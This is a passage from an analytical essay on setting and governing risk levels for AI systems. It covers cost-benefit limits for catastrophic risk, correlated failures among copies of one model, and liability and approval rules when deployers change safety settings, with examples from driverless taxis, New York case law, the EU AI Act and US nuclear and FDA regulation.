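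This stopping rule uses a factor of 1, which is the ordinary break-even point. Three of the five authors list an affiliation with HSE, which asks for gross disproportion in its own guidance. With a factor of 3, the company would have to pay up to about £15,300 for the same information. The factor would also change the choice of method. If the failure costs stood for harm to people and the company multiplied them by ten, referral would be better than the inspector only when about 98% of welds were sound.

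The example assumes that inspectors never make mistakes. Di Francesco and colleagues call this unrealistic, but chose it to give the model the hardest possible competition. A real comparison would include inspectors' errors and might favour the model more often. Either way, the calculation works because the company can test the model on hundreds of images and put a finite price on a failed weld.

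### Risks too large or uncertain to calculate

Neither condition holds for the worst harms people fear from AI. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) study safety cases for the most capable models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They observe that if deploying a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity in the risk assessment "would appear to be infinite".

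An infinite loss would make the ALARP calculation useless. Any reduction in its probability would have an infinite benefit, so no safeguard could cost too much. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards until it stopped running the model. If every option carried some chance of catastrophe, including leaving the field to a less careful rival, they would all have the same infinite expected loss and the calculation couldn't rank them.

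Making the loss finite doesn't help much. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, and each death still counts as £2 million. The loss is £16 quadrillion, far more than the world produces in a year. Now suppose a safeguard costs £100 million a year. How much it lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe decides everything:

| Reduction in yearly chance | Benefit a year | Cost divided by benefit |
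| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | £16 billion | 0.006 |
| 1 in a billion | £16 million | 6.25 |
| 1 in a trillion | £16,000 | 6,250 |

The safeguard is clearly worth its cost in the first row and clearly not worth it in the last, and no experiment could show which row is right. The £2 million figure is also doubtful here, because what people would pay to avoid a small risk to themselves is a poor guide to the value of preventing the end of humanity.

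Feakins and colleagues think ALARP eases the problem of infinite severity, because a developer could deploy a model once the cost of further safeguards would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But gross disproportion is a comparison of cost with benefit, so calculation can't settle the test when the benefit is infinite or unknown. Their answer works better if the developer treats the test as a reasoned argument instead of a sum, as ONR does when it calls the test primarily qualitative. The developer would then explain what else it could do and why it hasn't, using evidence from the whole life of the system. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of careful engineering decisions throughout development, not just because they pass final tests.

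Someone still has to decide when an argument in words is good enough. Feakins and colleagues say at one point that regulators, users and developers need to decide how much residual risk to tolerate, and at another that the duty holder decides whether to accept it. The difference matters greatly when the risk is of a catastrophe, because the duty holder would be accepting that risk on behalf of everyone.

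HSE usually responds to this kind of uncertainty with precaution. Its major-hazards note applied the precautionary principle when there was good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if unlikely, and the science was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to confidently rule out a safeguard. Good reason could mean evidence or a plausible account of how the harm would happen. Under this rule, a developer couldn't reject a sensible safeguard just by producing a low estimate of the risk. The rule helps decide who bears the burden of proof, but not how much precaution is enough. It also helps little when caution could plausibly cause harm itself, for example if a filter on biology questions delays work on a vaccine.

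Sensitivity analysis helps in a more limited way. If the company varies the taxi figures and the test keeps picking setting 2, it can be fairly confident in that choice. In the catastrophe example, the ratio varies a million-fold, so the analysis mainly shows that the company shouldn't rely on the ratio. Some choices are still clear despite that uncertainty. A safeguard that costs £10,000 a year passes in all three rows. And if two safeguards cost the same, but one stops 99% of attacks and the other stops 90% of the same attacks, the developer should choose the first, however many attacks it expects.

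The remaining reply is a hard ceiling on risk, above which the developer can't run the system whatever the benefit. British law already works somewhat like this for the highest risks. HSE's guidance for chemical sites called for action "almost irrespective of cost" when the risk to an individual was intolerable, and ONR doesn't let a company use cost-benefit analysis to justify such a risk. With a ceiling, nobody has to put a price on humanity, but someone still has to estimate whether the system's risk is below it.

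The existing British figures can't simply be extended to cover this. The guidance for chemical sites started from HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident killing 50 people, and assumed that the tolerable chance halves when the number of deaths doubles. Applied to 8 billion deaths, that gives a ceiling of 1 in 800 billion a year, which nobody could check. The guidance also said that HSE's policy was not to enforce reductions in purely societal risks. An AI catastrophe might be that kind of risk, with a tiny yearly chance of death for each person but an enormous number of deaths if it happened.

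A ceiling for catastrophic risk therefore has to refer to things people can observe, such as whether a model crosses a capability threshold and how often skilled testers get past its safeguards. A regulator could forbid deployment when a model crosses the threshold and its safeguards fail too often. Whoever chose those limits would still have to judge how much danger is acceptable, but developers, regulators and outside testers could check whether a setting met them.

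## Whether one setting shared by many copies changes the right level of risk

The taxi example used the number of deaths across a whole city in a year, which is what a regulator or a large company would consider. A passenger, who thinks about one journey, can prefer a different setting for the same car, even when everyone agrees on the odds and on how bad each outcome would be.

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) traces the difference to what she calls the moral proxy problem. Today's AI systems can't bear moral responsibility, so they make decisions on behalf of people, but it is often unclear which people. A system could act for the person who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a car's owner, or for someone who controls many systems at once, such as a designer or a regulator.

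### One lane change and 100,000 of them

In Thoma's main example, a driverless car on a British dual carriageway approaches someone stumbling at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 0.3% chance that the person falls in front of it and dies. If it moves over, there is a 0.1% chance that it collides with a car coming up behind, killing the two people in that car. The driverless car's passenger is safe either way.

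Staying causes 0.003 deaths on average and moving over causes 0.002, so a risk-neutral car moves over. Thoma thinks that even with time to reflect, many people would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. She considers this neither irrational nor immoral. A car that acts for its owner should therefore be able to make the cautious choice, either through a personal risk setting or, if the owner's attitude to risk is unknown, through the cautious default Buchak recommends.

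Suppose a designer has to settle 100,000 such independent cases at once. Staying would kill about 300 people and moving over would kill about 200. Thoma puts the chance that moving over kills more than 250 at about 0.7%. The chance that it kills at least as many people as staying is about 1 in 10,000. She argues that it would be unreasonable to insist on the cautious option at this scale.

Her other example is a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. At one, the team will certainly save one person. At the other, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Choosing the certain rescue seems reasonable for a single decision. Over 100 independent decisions, however, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

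The number of decisions needed depends on how much better the gamble is. Thoma also considers a version in which the chance of saving three is 34%, so the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 decisions, it would still do worse than the certain rescue about 46% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take about 27,000 decisions.

Human drivers and rescue coordinators rarely face such choices more than once, and they have little time to follow official guidance when they do. With automation, designers have time to decide in advance and can decide for everyone. Thoma notes that the case for risk neutrality may also apply to people other than designers if they face the same risky choice very often. A deployer can be in this position, as when a hospital screens thousands of patients.

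Designers usually build systems to get the best average result, and most of the models in the lottery tests described earlier behaved roughly this way. Thoma argues that designing for the best average tacitly treats the system as acting for designers and regulators.

### Why neither answer is free of cost

The lane change differs from Gogoll and Müller's dilemma, in which everyone is safer if they all give up the selfish setting. In the lane change, no car's odds depend on what the others do. A risk-averse owner therefore gains nothing from an agreement to move over, so someone has to decide whose view counts.

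Many writers, including Clatterbuck and colleagues, hold that designers and users share responsibility for what a system does. Thoma thinks the moral proxy problem makes this harder to defend. If designers program cars to stay in their lanes to respect owners' caution, it seems unfair to blame the designers for the extra deaths. If they program cars to move over because this saves lives overall, it seems unfair to blame an owner for a crash that the owner would not have risked. Owners choose to use the car, but Thoma finds it natural for them to resist blame for programming that makes sense only as a policy for a whole fleet. Anyone who must answer for a decision has some claim to have it framed from their own point of view, and a car's programming can't satisfy both the designer's and the owner's claims when they conflict.

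She doesn't choose between the two answers, because both require a sacrifice. If systems act for users, designers must knowingly pick designs that will almost certainly do more harm overall, and regulators should not intervene. If systems act for designers and regulators, then governments and technology companies gain control they didn't have before, and impose one attitude to risk where reasonable people differ. Users may also feel less responsible for their systems, or have to live with the memory of a harm they would not have risked.

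The owner's claim is weaker in the lane-change case than Thoma's even-handed treatment suggests, because only strangers are in danger. A stranger equally likely to be the person at the roadside or either of the two people in the other car would have a 0.1% chance of dying if the driverless car stays in its lane and about a 0.07% chance if it moves over. If the car stayed because its owner was reluctant to risk two deaths at once, that stranger would be less safe.

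### When every copy makes the same mistake

Thoma states that her totals assume independent cases. When cases are independent, good luck on one road tends to offset bad luck on another. Copies of one model are not fully independent, because they all estimate risk in the same way. If the software underestimates how fast cars approach from behind, it does so in every vehicle.

Suppose the true chance of a fatal crash when moving over is 0.4%, not 0.1%. Moving over then kills 800 people, 500 more than staying would. It loses its advantage once the true chance exceeds 0.15%, and it is easy to be wrong by that much about something so rare. If the estimate is too low by that much, having more cases only makes the extra deaths more certain.

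A designer might think there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 0.4% and a 90% chance that it is 0.1%. Moving over would then kill 260 people on average, which is still fewer than 300. A risk-neutral designer would choose it as long as the chance of the higher figure was below one in six. But the policy now has a 10% chance of killing 500 more people than the alternative. Thoma's argument for risk neutrality relied on near-certainty of a better total, so it can't show that a regulator who refuses this gamble is unreasonable.

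Shared errors make the total harder to predict whichever option the designer chooses. They aren't always a reason to choose the option that looks cautious, because the estimate for staying could be wrong too.

### How correlation adds up

If n outcomes each have variance σ² (a measure of spread), and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The correlation is 0 when outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they always occur together. The first part, nσ², is the variance that independent outcomes would have. The bracket multiplies it because each outcome tends to move with the n − 1 others. Dividing the expression by n² gives the variance of the average outcome. As n grows, this falls towards ρσ², so if the correlation is positive, adding more cases cannot remove all the uncertainty.

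With 100,000 lane changes and an average of 200 deaths, even very small correlations have large effects:

| Correlation between cases | Standard deviation of total deaths | Equivalent number of independent cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 66 | 9,100 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 990 |
| 0.01 | 630 | 100 |

The designer's 10% doubt about the crash estimate amounts to a correlation of only about 0.0006, but it makes the standard deviation about eight times as large.

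Waymo's driverless taxis show how a whole fleet can share a fault. In June 2026, the company recalled more than 3,800 of them after vehicles drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis*, 2026). The US regulator NHTSA said all the recalled vehicles had the fault (ABC13 Houston, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after some entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

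Every car had the construction-zone fault, but it could affect only those that came across a closed road. Crashes are therefore much less correlated than might be expected from such similar software. The correlation rises when many cars meet the same conditions at once, such as during a snowstorm or after road markings change.

### How often language models fail together

The closest evidence on copies of one language model comes from Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. They gave pairs of AI agents 18,000 retail and finance tasks, such as totalling orders and checking transaction limits, and scored the results with fixed code. The first agent always ran on the same small open model and passed its work to the second. The researchers varied the model behind the second agent, with 6,000 tasks for each pairing:

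| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both would fail if independent | Both failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Another model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Another company's model | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

When the agents were copies, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Some of this overlap could come from the first agent passing on its errors, but copies that never saw each other's work still failed together on 83% to 85% of such tasks. Switching to a different model reduced the association between failures, but choosing one from a different company did not consistently reduce it further.

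This model failed more than a third of its tasks, so the percentages don't carry over directly to stronger systems. But stronger models also share errors. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated runs of one leading model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so the problem may persist as AI improves.

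In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli divided the number of judges, n, by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is that correlation, and found that the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Panels of people were equivalent to roughly twice as many independent judges, although Kohli estimated this from pooled answers instead of following individuals.

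Pairwise correlations can also understate the risk that all models fail at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, at least one model always answered correctly, but when Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on 10 of 79 questions.

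All these studies gave the models the same questions, but cars on different roads face different situations, so correlations of 0.4 or 0.8 are far too high to use for the lane-change case. The studies show that copies, and even rival models, share many weaknesses, but they don't measure how often separate users will run into one. They are still a reason not to assume independence, since a correlation of 0.001 between cases is enough to make the total very uncertain.

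### Which reasons for central control survive

Correlated errors give owners no reason to change their settings. The chance that one lane change ends in a crash is the same whether or not thousands of other cars are making the same mistake. An owner also can't see the pattern, because most people who ride in a fleet of more than 3,800 cars would not notice 13 incidents. Only a developer, a regulator or a large deployer has both the data to detect a shared fault and a reason to care how large the total harm could become.

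There is therefore still a case for some central control, and in one respect it is stronger. But the central party no longer has to be risk-neutral. On Thoma's assumptions, whoever decides for everyone should accept a gamble that a cautious individual could refuse. When the copies share errors, that party may have more reason for caution than any individual has, because only it faces the possibility of 500 extra deaths from one mistake.

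Risk neutrality remains a good policy when the causes of failure are local and mistakes are soon discovered. Whether a rescue team saves three people depends largely on the injuries and traffic at that accident, and the centre learns the result quickly. If its 50% estimate were badly wrong, it would probably notice within a few dozen cases. A developer has a much weaker case for overriding cautious users when its estimate comes from the model itself and the harm is rare.

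Central control also lets one software update correct every copy, but a failed correction reaches every copy too. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its taxis were driving past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the update. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

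### What varied settings can and can't do

Shared errors strengthen the case for not running every copy in the same way. Suppose the designer has the same 10% doubt as before and can choose how many of the 100,000 cases end in a lane change:

| Cases in which the car moves over | Deaths if the crash chance is 0.1% | Deaths if it is 0.4% | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 200 | 800 | 260 |
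| Half | 250 | 550 | 280 |
| None | 300 | 300 | 300 |

Splitting the cases causes 20 more deaths on average than always moving over, but it prevents 250 deaths if the estimate is wrong. A regulator that especially wants to avoid the worst result could reasonably choose to split them.

Variety also helps people find mistakes. If cars moved over in only the first 10,000 cases, the designer would expect about 10 fatal crashes at the lower rate and 40 at the higher one, a large enough difference to tell the two rates apart. Stopping there would limit the extra deaths to about 50 instead of 500.

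None of this requires users to choose. A developer could assign different settings, and would learn more by assigning them at random, since people who choose a bold setting may also drive on different roads. If most users kept the default, letting them choose would produce little variety. Variety among deployers is more useful, because hospitals or police forces that choose thresholds from their own evidence don't all depend on one estimate. By contrast, an error in the single national threshold for British police searches affects every force.

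Giving copies of the same model different settings does not remove the blind spots they share. If a content filter wrongly gives a dangerous prompt a severity score of 10, the prompt passes at a cut-off of 20, 40 or 60. Protection against that kind of error requires a different model or a different kind of safeguard.

Buying from another company does not reliably provide that protection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge the same factual claims and read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly. This is because two models can accept the same false claim by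 chance as well as through a common weakness, so their individual error rates matter too. Adding weaker models can also make results worse. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Choosing models that differ in relevant ways works somewhat better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the structure of 38 models' answers to ordinary chat prompts and picked groups of five models that differed most. Under majority vote, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability.

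Variety can help more when the main worry is that the same people lose everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers all used one model's ranking, three-quarters of applicants would get no interview. When each employer picked a model at random, about 20% got none, though independent rankings would have left out only 0.3%.

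## Who answers for a changed setting, and how changes are approved and recorded

An AI system can injure someone after its buyer changes the setting it was sold at. If a taxi company moves its cars from setting 3 to setting 4 and one hits a cyclist, the developer can say that it didn't choose setting 4, and the company can reply that the developer offered it. American courts have dealt with a similar argument for decades, about safety equipment that manufacturers sell as an option.

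### When a buyer turns down a safety feature

In 1988 a reversing school bus severely injured Concetta Scarangella, a driver for Huntington Coach, in the company's parking yard. The bus's maker, Thomas Built Buses, offered an alarm that sounded whenever a driver selected reverse. Huntington's president, who had worked there for over 30 years, knew about the alarm but decided not to buy it because "it screams" and the yard's neighbours were already unhappy about noise. He told drivers to use the horn instead.

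Scarangella argued that a bus without the alarm was defective. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Scarangella v. Thomas Built* (1999), the judges agreed with the trial court that a jury should not hear this claim. New York normally makes manufacturers pay for injuries from a defective design even if they were careful, because they are best placed to find the defect. The court made an exception for optional safety equipment when three conditions hold:

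1. The buyer knows the product thoroughly and is actually aware that the safety feature is available.
2. There are normal circumstances of use in which the product is not unreasonably dangerous without the feature.
3. The buyer is in a position to weigh the benefits and risks of going without the feature in its own intended use.

This is the argument from local knowledge that deployers make. Huntington knew its drivers, its yard and its neighbours, and Thomas did not.

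The exception frees the manufacturer from liability, but the buyer may not have to pay either. New York's workers' compensation law protected Huntington from a direct suit by its employee, so neither company owed Scarangella damages for the missing alarm.

Later cases show how much depends on each condition. In a 2021 appeal that the New York Courts published, an employer testified that he "didn't know" his truck could have had a reversing alarm, which put the first condition in dispute. The manufacturer did better in *Cordani*, a 2005 case on FindLaw, where the employer had tested several makes of forklift before choosing which to lease.

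The New York Court of Appeals decided *Passante v Agway Consumer Prods., Inc* (2009) on the second condition. Samuel Passante was standing on the hinged edge of a loading ramp when the truck it rested on drove away, and he fell. His employer had declined a device that locks trucks in place. The court let his case go ahead because the defendants hadn't shown that the ramp was reasonably safe in normal use without the device. Their own evidence included a sales brochure that called the gap between dock and truck a "Danger Zone" and warned that trucks could move even with their wheels blocked.

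Judge Smith, dissenting, accused the majority of overruling *Scarangella* without saying so. Smith read the second condition as requiring only that some buyers can safely do without the feature, and thought each buyer should then decide whether it is one of them. Even the cheapest locking device would have raised the ramp's price by more than half.

The third condition was at issue in *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York, Inc.*, which the New York Court of Appeals decided in 2019. Elias Fasolas rented a small loader, and a tree came through its open front and crushed him. The rental firm had bought the machine without a door kit that cost $800 to $1,000. A jury awarded $1 million and put half the fault on the rental firm and half on the manufacturer and its distributor. The Court of Appeals ordered a new trial for the manufacturer and distributor. It held that a buyer's control over how people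 use the product is relevant but not decisive, so a manufacturer can sometimes rely on a rental firm's judgement. Judge Rivera objected that the person in danger was the customer, who lacked the rental firm's knowledge of the machine and the door.

Other states have different rules. According to ALFA International's *When No Good Deed Goes Unpunished*, the New Jersey Supreme Court held that decisions about safety devices on industrial machinery "should not be left to purchasers". The court made an exception only for a device that would make the machine unusable for its intended purpose.

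### The New York test applied to an AI deployer

Suppose the taxi company relaxes its cars from setting 3 to setting 4 in New York, and the court treats the software as a product, which is not settled. To meet the first condition, the developer would need to show that the company knew what it was giving up. A menu label such as "assertive" would hardly be enough, but a table of expected deaths at each setting might be. In *Fasolas*, the distributor went through a delivery checklist with the rental firm, but according to Rivera the list didn't mention the door by name.

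The second condition could be decided either way. If Smith is right, the developer only has to find some normal use in which setting 4 is reasonably safe, such as daytime trips on quiet, dry roads. The majority in *Passante* asked about the product as buyers would normally use it, which for a taxi includes busy streets full of cyclists. If the developer's own documents warned customers about setting 4, the injured cyclist's lawyer might quote those warnings against it.

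The company probably meets the third condition, because it knows its routes and customers. But the people at risk in Huntington's yard were mostly bus drivers who could keep clear of reversing buses, with no children or other pedestrians present. Cyclists can't tell which setting a passing taxi is using. The exception fits much better when a software company lets an AI agent edit the company's own files without asking, because the company is mainly risking its own work.

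An AI deployer also often removes a safeguard that was on by default, whereas Huntington declined to buy one. New York has separate rules for removed safeguards. In *Robinson v Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in a machine's safety gate, and the manufacturer was not liable for the altered machine. In *Lopez v Precision Papers* (1986), the court allowed a claim over a forklift with a removable overhead guard, because a manufacturer can be liable if it purposely builds a product to work without a safety feature. A risk setting is meant to be changed, so it looks more like the removable guard.

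New York's exception is fair between two companies that both understand the risk. It is less fair to an injured stranger, whose claim against the developer may depend on what the deployer knew. New Jersey's approach protects strangers better, but it could lead developers to withdraw bold settings that some deployers could use safely.

### When a deployer becomes the provider under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties for high-risk systems on the provider. Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, for instance by using a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

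A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan when it assessed the system against the Act, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A hospital that moves a cut-off within the range the provider assessed therefore stays a deployer. If the hospital bypasses the limit and the system is no longer accurate enough to comply, it probably becomes the provider. It would then have to assess the risks, write the technical documentation and show that the altered system complies. The original provider stops being the provider of that particular system, but normally has to give the hospital information and technical access.

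This test depends on whether the provider foresaw the change, which has little to do with how much risk the change adds. Suppose a European police force uses face-matching software with the error rates that the National Physical Laboratory measured in Britain. If the provider had assessed every threshold from 0.70 to 0.90, the force could lower its threshold from 0.85 to 0.75 without becoming the provider, even though false matches would rise from 2 to 131 per 1,000 searches for people not in the database.

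The postponement of the Act's high-risk rules also delays these duties. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the delay did not change the obligations on risk management, data and human oversight.

### Product liability in Europe from 9 December 2026

A separate law, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals with compensation. It counts software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, even without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. In the first version, neither directive covered products that reached the market on 9 December itself. *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

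EU countries have to write the directive into national law by the same date. Germany's parliament was due to vote on its bill on 8 October, according to *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026), and passed it that week, according to a press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A directive generally can't impose duties on private companies until a country writes it into national law, so people injured in Austria may have to rely on the older law for a while.

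Suppose the developer sells complete driverless cars to a taxi company, and one of them injures a cyclist after a change of setting. The directive would probably work like this:

| Change | Who answers as manufacturer | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company picks setting 4 from the menu | The developer, if the car is defective at that setting | It foresaw the change and consented to it |
| The company disables a limit against the developer's terms | Probably the company | It made a substantial modification outside the developer's control |
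| The developer makes setting 4 the default in an update | The developer, if the update makes the car defective | It controlled the update |
| A passenger picks a brisk driving profile | The developer, if the profile makes the car defective | A passenger's act doesn't reduce the cyclist's claim |

The directive relies on product safety law to define a substantial modification. Where that law sets no threshold, a change counts only if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also raises the risk or changes the hazard. The recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, are looser. In the text published by the Council of the EU, they list a changed "risk profile" as one of several alternatives, and they confirm that a software change can qualify. A court would probably give more weight to the article,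 so choosing a setting from a menu that the developer had assessed would rarely count as a substantial modification.

The second row of the table is uncertain for another reason. The directive's definition of a manufacturer's control includes the ability to supply software updates. A developer that runs its model on its own servers always has that ability, so a lawyer could argue that every change to the model is within the developer's control. But the recitals focus on what the manufacturer supplied or agreed to, which would let a developer avoid liability when a customer broke the developer's rules.

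A substantial modification also makes the system legally a new product. If a company bought software in 2025 and substantially modified it in 2027, the new directive would apply to the modified version, and the ten-year limit on claims would start again.

European and New York law differ most in the first row. A European developer can't defend itself by showing that the taxi company was well informed and chose setting 4 anyway. It also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the cyclist, though it can ask the taxi company for reimbursement. The cyclist still has to show that the car was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. When the technology makes this excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect if the cyclist shows that one is likely.

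The directive covers only death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, so victims of many other AI harms can't use it, such as people who are wrongly arrested or whose job applications are wrongly rejected by software. It also gives victims no claim against a deployer that merely made a careless choice of setting from the available options. To sue that deployer, they have to use national negligence law and prove fault.

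The Commission had proposed a directive to make such claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers had split by late October over whether to revive the idea. For now, a deployer can profit from relaxing a setting while the developer is easier to sue, which gives developers a good reason not to offer dangerous settings.

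### Changes an operator can make without asking

Lawsuits come after someone is hurt. Two American regulators instead control changes in advance, and either system could work for risk settings.

One is a rule for nuclear power plants, 10 CFR 50.59. A plant's licence rests on a safety analysis report, which describes the plant and the accidents it can withstand. An operator that wants to change something goes through these steps:

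1. It checks whether the change affects the plant or procedures as the report describes them. If not, the rule doesn't apply.
2. It checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are binding limits in the licence. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can approve that.
3. It answers eight questions. Four ask whether the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of accidents or equipment failures that the report analysed. The others ask about new kinds of accident, failures with new results, limits that protect the barriers around radioactive material, and changes to the method of analysis.
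4. If any answer is yes, it needs the NRC's approval first. If every answer is no, it can go ahead, but it must keep a written explanation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

Until the NRC revised the rule in 1999, any increase in risk, however small, could require approval. Industry guidance that the NRC endorsed now treats a rise in the radiation dose from an accident as minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current estimate and the legal limit. The new dose must also stay within a second, often stricter guideline.

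The taxi example shows how such a test could go wrong. The tolerability limit for 100,000 people allows an average of 10 deaths a year, and setting 3 causes 0.7. Moving to setting 4 adds 0.5, which is less than a tenth of the gap (0.93), so the change would count as minimal even though deaths rise by 71%. It would also put the cyclist who faces ten times the average risk over the limit. The nuclear rule's separate test of how often accidents happen would probably stop the change, but a regulator that borrowed only the gap test would miss it.

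Small changes can also add up. If an operator uses up a tenth of the remaining gap ten times in a row, it has used 65% of the original gap, even though each step looked minimal. A rule for AI should therefore require every relaxation to be measured from the last setting that someone outside the company approved.

The nuclear equivalent of a risk setting is the point at which an automatic system shuts down the reactor. The shutdown points for the most important safety variables are part of the technical specifications, so operators can't relax them on their own authority. 10 CFR 50.59 lets operators make some changes themselves, but these are mostly of other kinds, such as replacing a pump or rewriting a procedure. This suggests that deployers of an AI system could make small adjustments themselves, but that the limit that protects strangers should be part of the approval.

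The rule also assumes that a good safety analysis already exists. Few AI deployers have one, and without it nobody can say whether an increase is minimal.

### Ranges approved in advance

The other system comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. AI software changes often, so in 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device.

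Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer's plan for changes should have three parts. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it expects to make. It sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing each one, including the results that count as a pass. It also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make a listed change, run the agreed tests and release the new version without another application. If the change fails a test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

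This approach would suit the breast-screening tool described earlier, because its recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. A plan could let the developer reset the tool's threshold after any such upgrade, provided that the tool then meets set limits on local images. To use invented limits, it might have to recall no more than 10% of women and find at least 90% of the cancers that doctors found. The recalibrated tool in that study would have recalled 13% of women, so it would have failed the first limit, and the clinic would have continued screening without it.

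The 2022 law also guards against gradual drift. Manufacturers can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new one with the version the FDA originally cleared or approved.

The FDA's approach is the better starting point for risk settings. A developer usually knows every setting before it sells the system, so it can test them all and ask for approval of a range. The nuclear rule is more useful for changes nobody listed in advance, such as a taxi company expanding into a city with many more cyclists.

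An FDA plan binds the manufacturer, but a hospital that chooses a setting within the approved range may never have to explain its choice. Someone still has to record why the setting changed. Approving a range also shouldn't give a deployer standing permission to relax the setting, since British inspectors treat relaxation as exceptional even when the new arrangement might have been acceptable from the start.

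### What existing records leave out

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and substantial modifications and monitor how the system is working. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely, such as police face searches. Their logs must include at least when each use began and ended, the database searched, the images that led to a match and the people who checked the result. The list doesn't include the threshold, which is how similar two faces must be to count as a match, so an inspector could learn who checked a match without learning what the threshold was or who set it.

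Providers must also keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of their relevant changes to the system. A deployer that changes a setting within the permitted range has no matching duty. The logging rules also don't require a record of why a change was made, what harm is expected from it or who will bear that harm.

Six months is also short compared with the time victims have to sue. Under the new product liability directive, they have three years from when they learn of the damage, the defect and the company responsible, usually up to ten years after the product reached the market. A patient may discover two years later that a relaxed cut-off missed a tumour. By then the hospital may have deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep the record. Under the directive's recitals, courts should presume a product is defective if it lacks logging equipment required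 by law, but this doesn't help when the equipment worked and the log was later deleted.

Hospitals have better rules about who can change a setting on a patient monitor. A heart monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's pulse leaves a chosen range. From 2016 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, required them to have policies on who may set alarm limits, change them or turn them off. The international standard for medical alarms, IEC 60601-1-8, separates a hospital's stored presets from the limits that staff choose for one patient. A nurse can lower the limit for an athlete whose resting pulse is 45 without changing the preset for the next patient.

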